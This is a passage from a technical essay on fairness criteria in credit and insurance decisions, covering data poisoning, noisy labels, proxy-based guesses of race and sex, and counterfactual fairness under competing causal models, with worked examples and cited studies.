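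Equal opportunity is vulnerable to a different attack. Suppose group b is 10% of the population and the adversary again controls 1% of the data. It invents people in group b who look exactly like unqualified applicants but are recorded as qualified. They make up about 17% of the people in group b who are recorded as qualified. A perfect rule rejects them all, so its true positive rate appears to be 83% in group b, compared with 100% in group a. The lender can close the gap by rejecting 17% of the qualified people in group a, which adds mistakes for 7.6% of the population, or by accepting all the unqualified people in group b, which adds mistakes for 5%. Corrupting 1% of the data therefore lowers accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. If the adversary controlled only 0.01% of the data and group b were 1% of the population, the loss would be 0.5 percentage points, or 50 times the share corrupted.

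Demographic parity avoids this because, although the adversary can shift a small group's apparent selection rate a long way, the lender can correct the shift by changing decisions within that small group. Blum and colleagues show that these changes affect at most 2α/(1 − α) of the population, or about 2% when α is 1%. An earlier paper by Nikola Konstantinov and Christoph Lampert had found constant losses for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. In their setting, the lender could choose only from a fixed set of rules and so could not make small random corrections.

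These bounds concern accuracy, which depends mostly on decisions about the large group. They do not guarantee that a rule that looks fair on the corrupted data is fair in reality. If group b is 1% of the population and the adversary controls 1% of the data, group b's apparent selection rate can be wrong by as much as 50 percentage points. A lender could then satisfy demographic parity on the corrupted data, lose almost no overall accuracy, and treat group b very badly.

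### Wrong labels and counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness does not refer to the target or the label, so a rule can satisfy it even if every label is wrong, though the rule may then predict the wrong thing.

Suppose a patient's costs equal their illness plus their readiness to see a doctor, minus 2 if they belong to group b, whose members find it harder to get care. Suppose also that group membership affects neither illness nor readiness. A hospital that knows this model can add 2 back to the costs of patients in group b and rank everyone by illness plus readiness. This ranking is counterfactually fair, and it no longer penalises group b for its poor access to care. But in both groups, it still favours patients who readily see a doctor over some who are sicker. For example, a patient with an illness of 3 and a readiness of 3 ranks above one with an illness of 5 and a readiness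 of 0.

A correct label would not always make counterfactual fairness easier to satisfy. If group membership also made people sicker, say through worse housing, a hospital that ranked patients by their actual illness would violate the criterion, although it surely should rank them that way.

Wrong labels can also break the criterion when they become inputs to later decisions. Lenders commonly look at past defaults. Suppose a woman in group b repaid a loan, but her file lists it as a default, an error that would not have occurred if she had been in group a. A lender that rejects anyone with a recorded default will reject her, but would have accepted her if she had been in group a. Deleting her group from the file would not help, because the error would remain in her credit history.

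The lender could try to model the errors. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting labels, describes earlier work that used the causal structure of the data to model label noise and ensure counterfactual fairness at the same time. Such a method must assume how group membership affects the errors. The lender cannot work this out from the faulty records alone, because a group whose successes go unrecorded can look exactly like a group with fewer successes.

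## When group membership is itself a guess

So far the lender has known which group each applicant belongs to. Many lenders do not, often because the law stops them from asking.

US Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, lists exceptions for tests a lender runs on itself and for monitoring that other rules require. Mortgage lenders fall under the monitoring exception, so researchers can compare mortgage approvals by race.

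The legal pressure to measure gaps has also weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). A US lender may therefore face less legal risk from unequal selection rates than it did a year ago, but it still cannot ask most applicants about the group membership that would reveal those rates.

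The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. Amendments to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, now let firms process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a firm must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

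Sometimes group membership is unknown because nobody recorded it or because people prefer not to disclose it. The US tax authority, for example, does not collect data on race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the problem, cites a figure that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta.

### Guessing from a surname and an address

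The usual US method for guessing race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and updates it using where the person lives:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group b and the rest to group a, and that a member of group b is four times as likely as a member of group a to live in a certain neighbourhood. The odds that someone with that surname and address belongs to group b are 60/40 × 4 = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. This calculation assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to addresses.

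Meta agreed to build a system that uses a version of BISG when it settled a US government lawsuit over housing advertisements in 2022. Elzayn, Black and colleagues describe that case in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2024). They also tested the method on voters in six southern states who had stated their own race, and found an AUC between 85% and 90%.

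### How a guess shrinks a gap

Write Â for the guessed group. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the guess is right for 80% of each. Of every 100 people guessed to be in group a, 80 belong there and 20 belong to group b. Suppose also that, within each true group, errors in the guess are unrelated to the lender's decision. If the true selection rates are q in group a and q′ in group b, then

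measured rate for guessed a = 0.8q + 0.2q′

measured rate for guessed b = 0.2q + 0.8q′

measured gap = 0.6(q − q′)

If errors in guessing group membership shrink the measured gap to 0.6 times the true gap, a true gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.12. A lender that knows how accurate its guesses are can divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the true one. A measured gap of zero means the true gap is also zero.

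In general the factor is

P(A = a | Â = a) + P(A = b | Â = b) − 1

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, derive a matching limit on the error in the measured gap. Each of the two probabilities is the share of a guessed group that actually belongs to it, so the factor depends on group size as well as accuracy. If group b is 10% of the population and the guess is right for 80% of each group, only 31% of those guessed to be in group b belong there. The factor drops to 0.28, and a gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.06.

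Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of errors in guessing group membership, the gap between groups is measured most accurately when the errors fall as unevenly as possible on the groups. With equal groups and 20% of people misplaced, the measured gap is 0.6 times the true gap if the errors are balanced. If all the errors are members of group b mistaken for group a, it rises to 0.71 times the true gap, because everyone guessed to be in group b then belongs there.

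For equalized odds, errors in the guess must be unrelated to the decision within each group, separately among qualified and unqualified people. Suppose this holds for the original uneven test and the lender accepts everyone who passes. The true positive rates of 100% and 80% then look like 96% and 84%, and the false positive rates of zero and 20% look like 4% and 16%.

### Enforcing a criterion on the guess

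A lender that sets different rules for the guessed groups breaks the condition, because its decisions depend on the guess. In the example, the most accurate way to equalise the measured rates is to keep the rule for guessed group b unchanged and, in guessed group a, accept 87% of those who pass and 13% of those who fail. Both guessed groups then have a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%.

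In the true groups, the true positive rate is 90% for group a and 78% for group b, and the false positive rates are 10% and 22%. The real gap in each rate has fallen from 20 points to 11, although the measured gap is zero. Qualified people in group b are slightly worse off than before, because the lender mistakes some of them for members of group a and applies the less accurate rule to them.

### When the guess and the decision share information

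A lender may use the same information to guess an applicant's group and to make the decision. Errors in the guess are then likely to be related to the decision, so a measured gap of zero is only weak evidence that the true gap is zero.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with a counterexample about numerical predictions, which also works for loans. In the loan version, each group has 100 people with scores between 0 and 1, and the lender guesses that anyone scoring 0.5 or less belongs to group a. To satisfy demographic parity on the guessed groups, the lender accepts the higher-scoring half of each.

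| Score | Group a | Group b | Guessed group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 40 | 0 | a | Reject |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 40 | 0 | a | Accept |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | 60 | b | Reject |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20 | 40 | b | Accept |

The guess is right for 180 of the 200 people, and the lender accepts 50% of each guessed group. But it accepts 60% of the true group a and 40% of the true group b, because the 20 people wrongly placed in group b are the highest scorers in group a, and the lender accepts all of them.

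A rule designed for the true groups can also violate parity when it is applied to guessed groups. In a second counterexample, a rule satisfies parity when it uses the true group, but when it uses the guess, 25% of one group and 50% of the other receive predictions in the upper half of the range.

Without some assumption about the errors in the guesses, we cannot tell from the data even whether there is a gap between groups. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, prove this by comparing two worlds with identical scores and guesses. In both, half the people have high scores, and the guess places all the high scorers in one group and all the low scorers in the other. In the first world, scores are unrelated to the true group, and so are the guesses, so a lender that accepts the high scorers satisfies demographic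 parity. In the second, the guess is always right, so the same lender accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

Zhu and colleagues found a less extreme case in the COMPAS data on reoffending, where they guessed defendants' race from their names. Some models that appeared to have a gap of 0.02 had a true gap above 0.10. The guesses also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when the opposite was true. If the errors had been unrelated to the predictions, they would have shrunk every model's gap by the same factor without changing the models' order, so the errors here were probably related to the predictions.

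### Counting people in fractions

A lender can use the fractional counts mentioned earlier instead of placing each person in one group. In the counterexample above, a third of the people with scores above 0.75 belong to group a. Counting each person in that score range as one-third of a member of group a gives the correct selection rates, 60% and 40%.

Fractional counting works here because the decision depends only on the score, and the probabilities already take the score into account. It works badly when errors in the guess are unrelated to the decision. With the guess that was right for 80% of each group, it shrinks a true gap of 20 points to 7, while assigning people to their likelier group shrinks it only to 12.

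Elzayn and colleagues pair the fractional count with a second estimate. They fit a straight line relating the decision to each person's probability of belonging to group a, and use its slope as the estimated gap. The table shows the results of each method for the two examples.

| Gap in selection rates, in percentage points | Errors unrelated to the decision | Guess and decision both based on the score |
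|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 | 20 |
| Each person assigned to the likelier group | 12 | 0 |
| Fractional count | 7 | 20 |
| Slope of the line | 20 | 27 |

In both examples the true gap lies between the last two estimates or equals one of them. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the fractional count is too low and the slope too high if two patterns hold on average. First, among people with the same probability of belonging to group a, actual members are accepted more often than non-members. Second, among people who actually belong to the same group, those with a higher probability of belonging to group a are accepted more often. If both patterns are reversed, the fractional count is too high and the slope too low. Checking the patterns requires knowing the true group for a sample of people.

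Elzayn and colleagues tested their method on predicted voter turnout, using data on 150,000 people and the true race of 1,500 of them. Their bounds contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and were on average 3.8 times as tight as those from an earlier method by Nathan Kallus and colleagues. On COMPAS, with the true race of half of 1,226 people, they were 1.69 times as tight. The earlier method does not need anyone's true race, so part of the improvement comes from having more data. A lender that knew the true race of 1,500 people could also measure the gap among those people alone, to within about 5 percentage points if they were split into two equal groups.

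The larger dataset seems more useful for training a model than for measuring its fairness. In Florida, an unconstrained model had gaps of 28 to 29 percentage points in both selection rates and true positive rates. The new method met the fairness target on fresh data in all 12 experiments there, while training only on people whose race was known met it in none.

### A proxy that need not identify anyone

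Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, call a proxy multiaccurate if, for every rule a lender might choose, its fractional guesses add up to the true number of group b members among the applicants accepted. They argue that a lender can rely on such a proxy even if its guesses about individuals are wrong.

In the uneven test, for example, half of those who pass and half of those who fail belong to group b. If the lender's rule depends only on the test, counting everyone as half a member of each group gives the correct selection rates, although it reveals nothing about any individual. The guarantee covers only the rules used to build the proxy, so it no longer holds if the lender also starts to consider addresses.

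For demographic parity, the probability of belonging to the group given everything the lender observes is always a perfect proxy. Diana and colleagues prove that this probability also works for error rates if knowing the group gives no further information about the target once we know the inputs. That condition fails for a test that is noisier in one group, such as one where everyone who passes in group a is qualified but only 80% of those who pass in group b are. Counting everyone as half a member of each group would then give both groups a true positive rate of 90%, when the real rates are 100% and 80%.

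Generali Lince and colleagues also use the probability of belonging to each group, but to build the decision rule. On crime data from 1,994 US communities, plugging in a guessed group gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than an existing method that uses no such guess. Their own method, which combines each prediction with the group probability, came close to the results possible when the true group is known.

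### Worst-case bounds for equalized odds

*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) drops the assumption that errors in guesses of group membership are unrelated to decisions. It calculates the largest true gap in equalized odds that the measured rates allow, given how often the guesses are wrong in each direction.

Suppose the guess is 98% accurate, with 1% of the population wrongly placed in each group. The guessed groups are equal in size, half of each is qualified, and the lender accepts 70% of the qualified people in both, so the measured gap in true positive rates is zero. In the worst case, all the misplaced people are qualified, and the lender accepted everyone wrongly placed in group a and rejected everyone wrongly placed in group b. The true positive rates for the actual groups are then 66% in group a and 74%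 in group b, a gap of 8 points.

The formula requires four counts in each guessed group to be at least as large as the total number of people wrongly placed in that group: qualified people accepted, qualified people rejected, unqualified people accepted and unqualified people rejected. A lender can check this from its own data and the guess's known error rates. The uneven test fails the check however good the guess is, because the lender rejects almost no qualified people in guessed group a. Bharti and colleagues had a similar problem with Californian data on public health insurance, where their model's false positive rates were too low for the bounds to apply.

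They also show how to adjust decisions to minimise the worst case. Equalising the measured rates achieves this only if the guesses contain equally many errors in each direction. In one simulation with a 4% error rate, all in one direction, equalising the measured rates made the worst-case gap in false positive rates larger than with no correction.

The researchers tested their adjustment on a model that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. A second model guessed each patient's sex from the X-ray and was wrong 2.3% of the time. The adjustment lowered the guaranteed limit on the gap in true positive rates between men and women from about 10 percentage points to 6, with a small loss of accuracy. The actual gap was smaller when they equalised the rates measured using the guessed sex, but a hospital without the patients' true sex could not have known that. The adjustment therefore suits a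 hospital that must guarantee a limit more than one that wants the smallest likely gap.

### Counterfactual fairness without the group

The calculation behind counterfactual fairness first uses a person's actual group to infer their background, so a lender that guesses the wrong group infers the wrong background. With the uneven test, someone who failed is certainly unqualified if they are in group a, but has a 20% chance of being qualified if they are in group b.

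In the insurance example, the taste for red cars was X = 2A + U, where U is aggression, and the fair premium was proportional to X − 2A. Suppose the insurer instead subtracts 2Â, where Â is its guess at A, and the guess is right 80% of the time in either group. A driver in group 1 with an aggression of 3 has a taste of 5, so his premium is based on 3 if the guess is right and 5 if it is wrong, or 3.4 on average. Had he been in group 0, the average would have been 2.6. The correction removes only 60% of the group's effect, the same factor as before.

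Knowing the accuracy of the guess does not solve the problem here, although it did for selection rates. The insurer could make the two averages equal by subtracting 3⅓ × Â, but the driver would still face different possible premiums in the two groups, so the full definition would not be met. The guess is also part of the causal model. If group membership affects someone's surname or address, changing the group means recomputing the guess.

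Wang and colleagues note that the usual measures of counterfactual fairness, such as the share of people whose decision would change if their group did, cannot be applied directly when the group is missing. Bharti and colleagues say their bounds are not straightforward to extend to counterfactual fairness. A lender can avoid guessing people's groups by basing decisions only on factors that group membership does not affect, but it still needs a causal model to identify those factors and may have to guess their values too.

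### The privacy objection

Guessing people's race or religion without their consent can expose what they chose to keep private, and someone could use the guesses to discriminate. In January 2026, before the AI Act amendments passed, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended that firms process sensitive data to correct bias only when strictly necessary, within clear limits and with strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

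Bharti and colleagues reply that refusing to guess does not stop a model from learning the group indirectly and basing decisions on it. They add that their method needs only aggregate information about the data, which a firm can protect by adding noise. This is a good answer for measuring a gap, since an auditor can discard the individual guesses after counting. It is weaker for correcting a gap, because a lender that sets different rules for each group must guess every new applicant's group and act on that guess.

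Zhu and colleagues propose using deliberately poor guesses. If a lender has three guesses of each person's group, and their errors are independent and equally common, it can work out how accurate the guesses are without knowing anyone's true group. It measures the shares of people whom none, one, two or all three guesses place in group b. These shares give three independent equations, which are enough to find the size of group b and the guesses' error rate in each group, provided the guesses are better than chance. The lender can then correct the measured gap.

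On the COMPAS dataset, three programs predicted race from names with an average accuracy of 69%. Without correction, the measured gap in selection rates was off by 41% to 51% of its true size, depending on the model. The better version of the correction reduced this error to between 11% and 31%. The remaining error is unsurprising, because programs that all use the same names tend to make the same mistakes.

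For privacy, they suggest reversing each guess with 40% probability. Seeing one guess can then change the odds that someone belongs to a group by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. But the correction needs three guesses, and if the lender reverses them independently, seeing all three could change the odds by a factor of up to 1.5³, or about 3.4.

Another option is not to use group membership at all. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023), Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson compared 14 methods on four datasets. One method never used people's sex and gave more weight to cases the model got wrong. It achieved equalized odds for men and women under a variety of conditions. However, their measure averages the gaps in false positive and true positive rates, so gaps with opposite signs offset each other. The lender's uneven test would get a perfect score because its two 20-point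 gaps have opposite signs.

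## Counterfactual fairness when the background must be guessed

Counterfactual fairness depends on background variables that a lender cannot observe, even if it knows everyone's group. The lender has to infer them from the data and a causal model.

### When subtraction recovers the background

In the car insurance example, a driver's taste for red cars was X = 2A + U, so the insurer could subtract 2A and recover the driver's aggression, U, exactly. This works for any score that is the sum of a fixed group effect and an individual residual that group membership does not affect. A rule based only on the residual is counterfactually fair, because changing the person's group would not change the residual. If group and background are unrelated, the residual also has the same distribution in both groups, so the rule meets demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues prove this for any rule whose background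 variables the decision-maker can compute from A and X. If the rule also uses observed variables, these must be independent of the group once we know the background.

This gives the insurer a partial check on its model. If the residuals average higher in one group, either the insurer has the group effect wrong or group and background are related after all, but equal averages do not prove the model right.

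Ordinary regression can sometimes do the subtraction. In this example accidents equal aggression, so a regression of accidents on X and A predicts X − 2A, which is fair. But suppose belonging to group 1 also causes one extra accident, say because of worse roads. Accidents then equal U + A, and the regression predicts X − A. A driver with an aggression of 3 gets a prediction of 4 in group 1, but would have got 3 in group 0. To be fair, the insurer would have to compute U first and predict from U alone.

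In 2017 Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from college grades and entrance-test scores, and they believed race and sex affected both. One model subtracted the average effects of race and sex from each score and used the residuals. Another assumed a hidden trait, "knowledge", that was unrelated to race and sex and influenced all the grades and scores, with some randomness in each.

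The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used everything, 0.918 for the fair model that used residuals, and 0.929 for the fair model that used estimated knowledge. The fair models' errors were therefore 5% to 6% higher, and the residual model was the more accurate of the two because it made stronger assumptions. The researchers used students simulated from the knowledge model to check whether ordinary models were fair, so the check could not show whether the knowledge model itself was true.

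### When several backgrounds fit the same result

Subtraction fails when people with different backgrounds can have the same group and score. Inference then gives only a probability for each possible background, and these probabilities depend on the group. Someone who passes the lender's uneven test is certainly creditworthy if they are in group a, but has only an 80% chance of being creditworthy if they are in group b.

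Kusner and colleagues' algorithm handles this by drawing many possible backgrounds for each person and averaging the predictions. Suppose the lender wants to lend to everyone who is creditworthy and uses this average as each applicant's chance of getting a loan. In group a, the chance is 100% for people who pass and zero for people who fail. In group b, it is 80% for people who pass and 20% for people who fail. Half of each group gets a loan, so the rule meets demographic parity.

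It is not counterfactually fair, though. A woman in group a who passed is certain to get a loan. In group b she would have had an 80% chance of passing, so her chance of a loan would have been 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. Lending to the people who really are creditworthy would be counterfactually fair under this model. But the lender can act only on its estimate, and its estimate of her would have been different in group b.

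Decisions based on estimated backgrounds can also violate demographic parity. With the noisy credit scores, a single cutoff for estimated quality favoured group a, although quality had the same distribution in both groups.

### Another causal model with the same counts

All the calculations for the uneven test have used what we can call the glitch model. In this model, creditworthiness determines the test result, except that one person in five carries a glitch that reverses the result in group b. Only a lottery was counterfactually fair under this model.

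Suppose instead that the test detects, without error, whether someone keeps a household budget. Half of each group keeps one, and group membership has no effect on who does. In group a, people repay if and only if they budget. In group b, one person in five has finances tied up with those of relatives, who drain a budgeter's savings or bail out someone who does not budget. As before, 40 of the 50 people in group b who pass the test repay, and 10 of the 50 who fail it repay.

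Under this budget model, each person would have had the same test result if they had belonged to the other group. Accepting everyone who passes is therefore counterfactually fair, even in the strict sense that each person would have received the same decision.

| | Glitch model | Budget model |
|---|---|---|
| What group membership can change | The test result | Whether the person repays |
| Chance that someone in group b who passed would have passed in group a | 80% | 100% |
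| Counterfactually fair rules based on the test | Lotteries | Any rule that treats the same result alike in both groups |
| Lowest error rate when all mistakes count equally | 50% | 10% |
| Highest profit when a good loan earns 1 and a bad one loses 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Is lending to exactly the people who would repay counterfactually fair? | Yes | No |

The last row matters for a lender considering buying better data. Under the glitch model, a perfect prediction of repayment would turn a useless lottery into an ideal rule, but under the budget model the lender could not use that prediction at all, because for one person in five it would have been different had they belonged to the other group.

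*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* summarises such comparisons with two numbers, the share of rejected people who would have been accepted in the other group and the share of accepted people who would have been rejected. If the lender accepts everyone who passes, both shares are 20% under the glitch model and zero under the budget model.

 That 2026 paper takes both measures from earlier work, and both still need a causal model to supply the counterfactual results.

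Even assigning people to groups at random could not distinguish the two models, but indirect evidence could favour one. Finding that corrections to the credit files of people in group b turned wrong fails into passes would support the glitch model, while finding that the surprises came from events in the family after the test would support the budget model.

### When everyone must have the same chance

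The lottery result for the glitch model is a case of a general theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues. Let x be everything the decision-maker sees about a person, including the group. The theorem assumes a finite number of possible values of x, each of which occurs with positive probability. Let Z be some part or summary of x, and suppose that:

1. each person would have had the same Z in any group;
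2. a person with any given x might, in another group, have had any of the inputs there that share the same Z.

"Might" means with any probability above zero. Under these conditions, every counterfactually fair rule gives the same chance to everyone with the same Z. If the group influences everything the decision-maker sees, Z is empty and the rule must give everyone the same chance.

The proof applies the averaging argument from the pass-or-fail test separately to each set of people with the same Z. The highest chance of acceptance can equal an average of the other group's chances only if all of those chances are equally high.

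The theorem gives the right answer for both models of the uneven test. Under the glitch model, Z is empty, so only a lottery satisfies counterfactual fairness. Under the budget model, Z is the test result, so the lender may treat people who pass differently from people who fail, but must ignore their group.

The result does not apply if group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount, because each person then has only one possible score in the other group. It also does not cover versions of the criterion that compare average decisions over broader classes of people than those with identical inputs. It does cover some versions that prohibit only certain causal effects of group membership. For example, a college might accept the effect of race on how well prepared applicants are, but not its effect on their access to test coaching. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that if such a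 college sees only race and test scores, it must still admit everyone with the same probability.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the glitch could make qualified people in group b fail but could never let an unqualified person pass. Someone who failed in group a would then certainly have failed in group b, which breaks the second condition. It also means that people who fail must have the same chance of acceptance in both groups. Someone who passed in group b would certainly have passed in group a, so people who pass must also have the same chance in both groups. Someone who passed in group a would have failed in group b one time in five, so her chance of acceptance can match only if people who fail are accepted as often as people who pass, which again makes the decision a lottery.

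The theorem also depends on exact equality. If each person's chance of acceptance may differ slightly between the two worlds, the lender's error under the glitch model falls by as much as it did under equalized odds with the same tolerance and a hidden group. If only one person in a thousand carried the glitch, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points would let the lender accept everyone who passes.

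### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter prove two theorems, one of which is that every counterfactually fair rule satisfies demographic parity. They average the fairness condition over everyone in a group, assuming that background and group are unrelated. The conclusion holds for both models of the uneven test. A lottery selects from both groups at equal rates, and so does any rule that treats the same test result alike in both groups, because half of each group passes.

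The theorem fails if background and group are related, as they were for the bank that advertised mainly to the better-off members of group a.

The other theorem is that any rule that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. The proof treats the rule's output as the person's background variable. Because of parity, this invented variable is unrelated to the group, so a decision based on it does not change when the person's group changes.

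For a lender that accepts everyone who passes, this amounts to assuming that group membership has no effect on who passes. That is true under the budget model but false under the glitch model, where one in five of the people who passed would have failed in the other group. A lender that accepts those who pass in group a and those who fail in group b would also count as fair under the construction. That rule meets parity, but 40 of the 50 people it accepts in group b would default.

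According to Silva, the mistake is treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. In his counterexample, scores are normally distributed, and the decision-maker standardises them within each group by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The standardised scores have the same distribution in both groups, so applying any single cutoff to both groups satisfies demographic parity. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores a person would have in the two groups. Someone with a standardised score of x in one group would have a standardised score in the other with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ².

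Suppose the decision-maker accepts everyone above the average. The table follows a person who scored one standard deviation above it and was therefore accepted.

| Correlation ρ | Chance of acceptance in the other group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 0% |

The rule is counterfactually fair only in the top row. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody has a score in both groups. Rosenblatt and Witter recommend simple algorithms over existing methods for counterfactual fairness. One of these algorithms performs the same standardisation, so it too is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1.

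Rosenblatt and Witter prove that every rule that meets demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model, which is much weaker than their title suggests. They acknowledge that they start from the rule alone and build a causal model of their choice, and that a rule that meets parity may not be counterfactually fair once someone has specified the model. Their other theorem is more useful. It shows that if group and background are unrelated, a rule that fails parity cannot be counterfactually fair, so an auditor can reject some rules without knowing the rest of the causal model.

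Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, find a closer link between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. They assume that a school can recover each student's ability from the inputs and the group, but that the inputs also reflect luck, such as a distracting neighbour during homework. They compare students across groups with luck drawn anew in each group. Counterfactual fairness then means demographic parity among students of equal ability, which is stricter than demographic parity overall.

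To achieve it, they rank each student against others of the same group and ability, then give the student the average, across groups, of the predictions for students at that rank. They ran a simulation where ability raised scores in one group and lowered them in the other. A method that enforced only overall parity left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness, while theirs removed almost all of it. On the law school data, the parity method left about 9% and theirs about 1%, with nearly the same accuracy. These percentages depend on an estimate of "knowledge" from the 2017 model.

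The lender's error rate depends heavily on whether a person's luck with the test is fixed or redrawn. In the glitch model, the glitch stays with the person. Suppose instead that the test erred at random each time in group b, and that we compared fresh results in both groups. The lender could then comply by using the rule that satisfied equalized odds, which reverses one in five of group a's results. The error rate would be 20%, instead of the 50% of a lottery.

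### How much a wrong model matters

Even in the easy case, where a group effect shifts everyone's score by the same amount, a decision-maker can get the shift wrong by estimating it from unrepresentative data. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, imagine law school applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who manage to apply are probably exceptional, but a standard counterfactual calculation would treat them as average.

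Suppose the disability lowers the score of everyone who has it by 20 points, but few disabled people of ordinary ability apply. Disabled applicants might then average 68 points and the others 70, and a school with data only on its own applicants would add back 2 points instead of 20. Silva correctly replies that a disabled applicant would still rank at least as high as anyone else with the same score, provided that nobody would score lower without the disability. But the adjustment would still be 18 points too small.

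Another danger is confounding, where an unobserved factor affects two of the variables in the model. Suppose belonging to group b lowers schooling by 2 units, and each unit of schooling raises income by 1. A lender wants to use only the part of income that schooling does not explain. Unobserved family wealth raises both schooling and income, so the lender's regression overestimates the effect of each unit of schooling as 1.5 units of income. The lender then subtracts half a unit too much for every unit of schooling. Members of group b have 2 fewer units of schooling, so their residuals are one unit too high relative to group a's.

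*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) provides tools for measuring this kind of risk. The analyst assumes a level of confounding, and the method finds the largest violation of counterfactual fairness that this level could cause. The paper gives a fast procedure for confounding between two variables and a more general one for larger sets. An auditor can use these procedures to find out how much confounding would invalidate a claim of fairness, but they don't measure how much is actually present.

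In the schooling example, the lender could notice the mistake without such tools, because the residuals would have different averages in the two groups. A wrong choice between the glitch model and the budget model cannot be detected this way.

Errors in estimating the background do much more harm when they are related to the group. In the insurance example, suppose the insurer estimates aggression as (1 − λ)U + λX. Since X = 2A + U, this estimate equals U + 2λA, so it favours one group by an amount proportional to λ. Adding random noise to U would make the premiums less accurate but would not favour either group.

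Generali Lince and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of their method. When they added random noise to the estimate of ability, their measure of unfairness stayed below 0.05, compared with at least 0.33 for uncorrected predictions in their main simulation. When they mixed in the biased input instead, unfairness rose in proportion to the amount added before levelling off, while prediction error fell towards zero because the method was returning to the original biased predictions. A school that chose its estimate of ability by accuracy alone would therefore tend to choose a biased one.

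The reassuring result covers only noise that is the same in both groups, so it does not apply to the lender's uneven test or noisy credit scores.

In real data on law students, a neural network's estimate of ability also picked up information about race, and the researchers' method left roughly three-quarters of the original parity violation. Penalising the network for producing different estimates by race cut this to about 1%. But the penalty only makes the estimate unrelated to race, and the uneven test shows that a variable can be unrelated to the group without being the right background variable.

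Álvarez simulated two credit officers who used different causal models to assess the same 300 applicants from the German Credit dataset. The models differed only in whether sex directly affected credit risk. Both officers accepted applicants whose predicted chance of being a good risk was at least 70%.

| | Sex directly affects risk | No direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Women accepted | 24% | 44% |
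| Men accepted | 83% | 61% |
| Gap in selection rates, in percentage points | 59 | 17 |
| Accuracy of ranking (AUC) | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The officers disagreed about 65 of the 300 applicants (21.7%), and the data gave little reason to prefer either model. But both models ranked applicants barely better than chance, so a lender with stronger evidence about each applicant might see less disagreement. Álvarez also notes that his counterfactual comparisons summarise the whole pool of applicants and do not test whether each person would have been treated the same.

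Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once. For the uneven test, the glitch model would then be decisive, because any rule that satisfies it must be close to a lottery unless the tolerance is generous. Álvarez objects to merging rival models because doing so assumes that one true model exists and treats disagreement as noise. With his approach, an institution can learn how much depends on the disagreement, but it still has to choose a rule.

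### Can race be a cause?

Some critics think the question "what if this person had been of another race?" has no clear meaning. The statistician Paul Holland's slogan was "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign a person a different race. It is also unclear whether we would be changing the person's skin colour, parents, neighbourhood, or how other people treat them. According to Rosenblatt and Witter, Kasirzadeh and Smart argued in 2021 that counterfactual fairness may need an incoherent theory of social categories.

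One reply is to change only how the decision-maker perceives a person's race, as correspondence audits do. Nilforoshan and colleagues also mention experiments that hide a person's appearance. Such experiments are well-defined, but they do not test for counterfactual fairness. A lender that never learns anyone's group would always pass them, even if its own test was much less accurate for group b.

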